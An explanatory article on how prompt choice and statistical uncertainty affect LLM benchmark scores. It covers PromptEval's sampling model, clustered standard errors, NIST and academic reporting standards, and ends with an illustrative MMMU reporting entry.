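Running a hundred prompts on MMMU's 900 validation questions would take 90,000 responses. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates every prompt's score from responses to a small fraction of the prompt-question pairs.

The method first spreads the runs evenly. At each step, it picks a prompt with the fewest responses so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions that prompt hasn't yet been given. With a budget of 1,800 responses, each prompt would get 18 questions and each question would get two prompts.

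Averaging each prompt's 18 marks would exaggerate the differences between prompts, because each average would have a standard error of almost 12 points. If the prompts' true accuracies had a standard deviation of two points, the 95th percentile would appear to be about 20 points above the median instead of about three.

PromptEval instead fits a model to all the marks at once. The probability that prompt *i* leads to a correct answer on question *j* is

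$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where *θ*ᵢ is the quality of the prompt and *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of the question. A prompt that happened to get hard questions is therefore not penalised for them. If a question has difficulty −0.5, a prompt of quality 0 gets it right 62% of the time and one of quality 0.3 gets it right 69% of the time. On a very easy question, with difficulty −3, the same two prompts reach 95% and 96%.

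The more advanced versions model a prompt's quality as a function of its features, such as the number of line breaks or an embedding of its text. Results for one prompt then help estimate the quality of similar prompts. These versions were generally the most accurate.

The estimated score of a prompt combines the marks it received with the model's predictions for the remaining questions:

$$\hat{S}_i = \lambda_i\,\bar{Y}_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar{P}_i$$

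*λ*ᵢ is the share of questions that the prompt was run on, *Ȳ*ᵢ is the average observed mark on those questions, and *P̄*ᵢ is the average predicted probability on the rest. Sorting the estimates gives the distribution over prompts. The team suggests the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for what a user who knows little about prompting might get.

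Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three text-only benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it accurately estimated percentiles across 100 templates using only as many responses as two single-prompt evaluations. The median was usually easy to estimate, but the extreme percentiles, which matter most to evaluators worried about tuned prompts, needed more responses.

In the MMMU example, *λ* is 18/900, or 2%, so the fitted model supplies 98% of each estimate. That model also assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. This seems doubtful for multimodal tests, where an instruction to reason can help with an engineering problem but hurt traffic sign recognition. Fitting each subject separately, as the team did with MMLU, reduces the problem.

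The team also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. The models' overall scores changed little, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically differed by around ten points. Much of that difference may be chance, because MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject. If templates' results on the same question had a correlation of 0.7, the scores of a hundred equally good templates would span eight or nine points. At a correlation of 0.9, they would still span about five.

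The choice of prompt also matters when a model marks the answers. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers of four similar language models using 100 versions of the marking instructions, the ranking changed for 36% of the versions. An evaluator who uses a model as a judge should publish the judge's prompt as well.

### Standard errors for prompts that share questions

Testing ten prompts on the same 900 questions produces 9,000 results, but these provide much less information than results on 9,000 separate questions. At 56% accuracy, a formula that treats the results as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the average over the ten prompts. With a correlation of 0.7 between prompts, the correct standard error is 1.4 points.

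Miller gives a formula for marks that come in related groups, or clusters:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here *SE* is the simple standard error, *n* is the total number of marks, *s* with the subscripts *i* and *c* is mark *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average mark. The added term multiplies pairs of marks from the same cluster. It is positive when those marks tend to be right or wrong together, and close to zero when they are unrelated.

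Miller clusters related questions when calculating standard errors. MGSM, for example, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as unrelated gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and clustering them by problem raised it to 1.62. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51. When a model is tested with a sample of prompts, each question is a cluster made up of its scores under the different prompts.

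The standard error of 1.41 points assumes that the ten prompts are fixed. If they are a random sample from a larger pool whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, another ten prompts would have a slightly different average accuracy. Including this variation raises the standard error to 1.55 points.

To compare two models, Miller recommends working with the difference *d* between their marks on each question. The standard error for clustered questions is then

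$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j(d_{i,c}-\bar{d})(d_{j,c}-\bar{d})}$$

where *n* is the number of questions. When every cluster has just one question, this is practically the same as the paired formula that subtracts the correlation. If each model ran with several prompts, the evaluator can average its marks on each question over the prompts before taking the difference.

An evaluator can use the same quantities to work out in advance whether a comparison is worthwhile. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two prompts at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 56% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7, the difference has to be at least 3.6 points on MMMU's 900 validation questions. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,300 questions.

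Miller's formulas rely on having many questions. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. A later report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-3, instead recommends generalised linear mixed models, which describe each mark by the tested model's ability and the question's difficulty, much as PromptEval describes it by prompt and question. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

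NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the larger population of questions they represent. According to Executive Gov, a news site about US government contracting, the two can differ and need different calculations. An evaluator who cares only about the benchmark's questions can ignore the chance involved in selecting them, but Miller's standard errors include it. The mixed model's advantage depends on the model being specified correctly, and a simple formula is easier for readers to check.

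### What existing standards require

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, fixes the prompt most strictly. It specifies how to format questions, which solved examples to use and how to turn the model's probabilities into an answer, so any two evaluations that follow it are directly comparable. But it is aimed at base models and multiple-choice questions. It leaves written answers and chain-of-thought prompts to future work, and prompts changed multimodal scores most in those cases.

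*VHELM* (2024) applies holistic evaluation to vision-language models, measuring many aspects of their behaviour besides their main function. This reduces dependence on any one benchmark, but each score still comes from a particular prompt, so the wording still needs to be reported.

NIST has taken a less prescriptive approach with AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests that it released in draft in January 2026. It invited comments on the draft until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the guide advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures.

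The draft also discusses prompt sensitivity and how settings are documented. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for variation in prompt format. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. With both, outsiders could correct how answers were extracted and recalculate the score.

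The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that the agents often coped with technical failures but not with trivial rewording of their instructions. They therefore want stricter rules that make repeated runs and tests with paraphrases a basic part of an evaluation and require the report to include the results. These tests would reveal much of the variation that a single prompt hides, but five runs with each of five paraphrases would require 25 times as many responses. PromptEval's sampling could reduce that number, at least for questions with short answers.

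The Network's guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, covers prompt searches in the most detail. It addresses separate tuning data, a log of every iteration and the storage of prompt templates with the results. It doesn't require evaluators to report how many prompts they tried alongside the published score, so an evaluator could keep a thorough log and still publish only the score.

NIST's testing programme, AITE, relies more on secrecy. Developers submit models for testing on data they can't see, which prevents them from tuning prompts on the test questions. In one of the first tests, which concerns public safety events, models receive several images with text and return text (test specification, NIST, 2026). In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) promises that published results will include the dataset, task, model, metric and scores with their uncertainty, but the list doesn't include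 the prompt. Publishing the prompt's fixed wording too would be useful and wouldn't reveal any test questions.

Academic rules on uncertainty have a similar gap. A checklist in *AHELM* (2025), a study of models that process audio, requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. Its examples of variation include the split between training and test data, but not the prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes prompt techniques among the elements of an evaluation, but it aims to describe evaluations, not to set rules for them.

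### Do evaluators comply?

The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. In 2024, Miller wrote that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks, and named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a recent exception. But even that report's error bars were probably too narrow for reading tests, because they ignored the clustering of questions, and too wide for tests that give partial credit.

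Prompts seem to have been reported no better. Mizrahi and colleagues named several major model reports that left out their instruction templates, and Ismithdeen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers often report results from carefully selected prompts. When NIST announced its draft in 2026, it described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. None of these expert observations gives the share of reports that disclose a prompt or the number of prompts tried.

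Some third-party evaluators, such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, disclose much more about their setups than developers do. They have less to lose from disclosure than a developer whose lead may depend on a favourable setup. Voluntary guidance might have more effect if leaderboard operators rejected scores submitted without the prompt, the data split and the number of prompts tried.

### From a bare score to a full entry

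Suppose an imaginary model's result, "MMMU 56.8%, zero-shot", comes from the best of 12 prompts on the validation split. The full entry is below. All values are illustrative except the sizes of MMMU's splits.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main score | 55.1% on the 10,500 test questions, standard error 0.5 points |
| Model | Model X, version of 3 March 2026, through the developer's API |
| Type of evaluation | Zero-shot: no fine-tuning on MMMU, no solved examples |
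| Multiple-choice prompt | "Think step by step. Give the letter of the best option on the last line." |
| Open-question prompt | "Think step by step. Give a number or short phrase on the last line." |
| System prompt | None |
| Candidates | 12 pairs of prompts: the developer's default and 11 by the evaluators, all written before the first run |
| Choice of prompt | Highest accuracy on the 900 validation questions, with no rewriting after errors |
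| Validation scores | Best 56.8%, mean 54.0%, lowest 49.2% |
| Developer's default prompt | 53.6% on test, 1.5 points below the chosen prompt (95% interval 0.8 to 2.2) |
| Other models | Same 12 pairs and same rule for choosing |
| Settings | Temperature 0, reasoning mode off, at most 4,096 tokens, no tools or internet |
| Answer extraction | Published program that reads the last line; 1.8% of test responses unreadable and scored as wrong |
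| Runs | One per question |
| Published files | All prompts, responses and marks |

The original 56.8% still appears, but as the highest score in a search. Readers who want to know how the model does without tuning can use the 53.6%, and those who plan to copy the prompt can use the 55.1%. The paired interval shows that the chosen prompt is slightly better than the default on questions like these. Readers can also correct for how unreadable responses were handled. MMMU's official program would have assigned random answers to the multiple-choice ones, adding about 0.4 points.

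The entry takes 10,800 validation responses, plus 21,000 test responses because the evaluators ran both the chosen prompt and the default on the full test split. An evaluator with less money could run the default on a random sample of the test questions and accept a wider interval. A leaderboard without room for the whole table could link to it from a single line: "MMMU test 55.1% (standard error 0.5), zero-shot, best of 12 prompts on validation; default prompt 53.6%."
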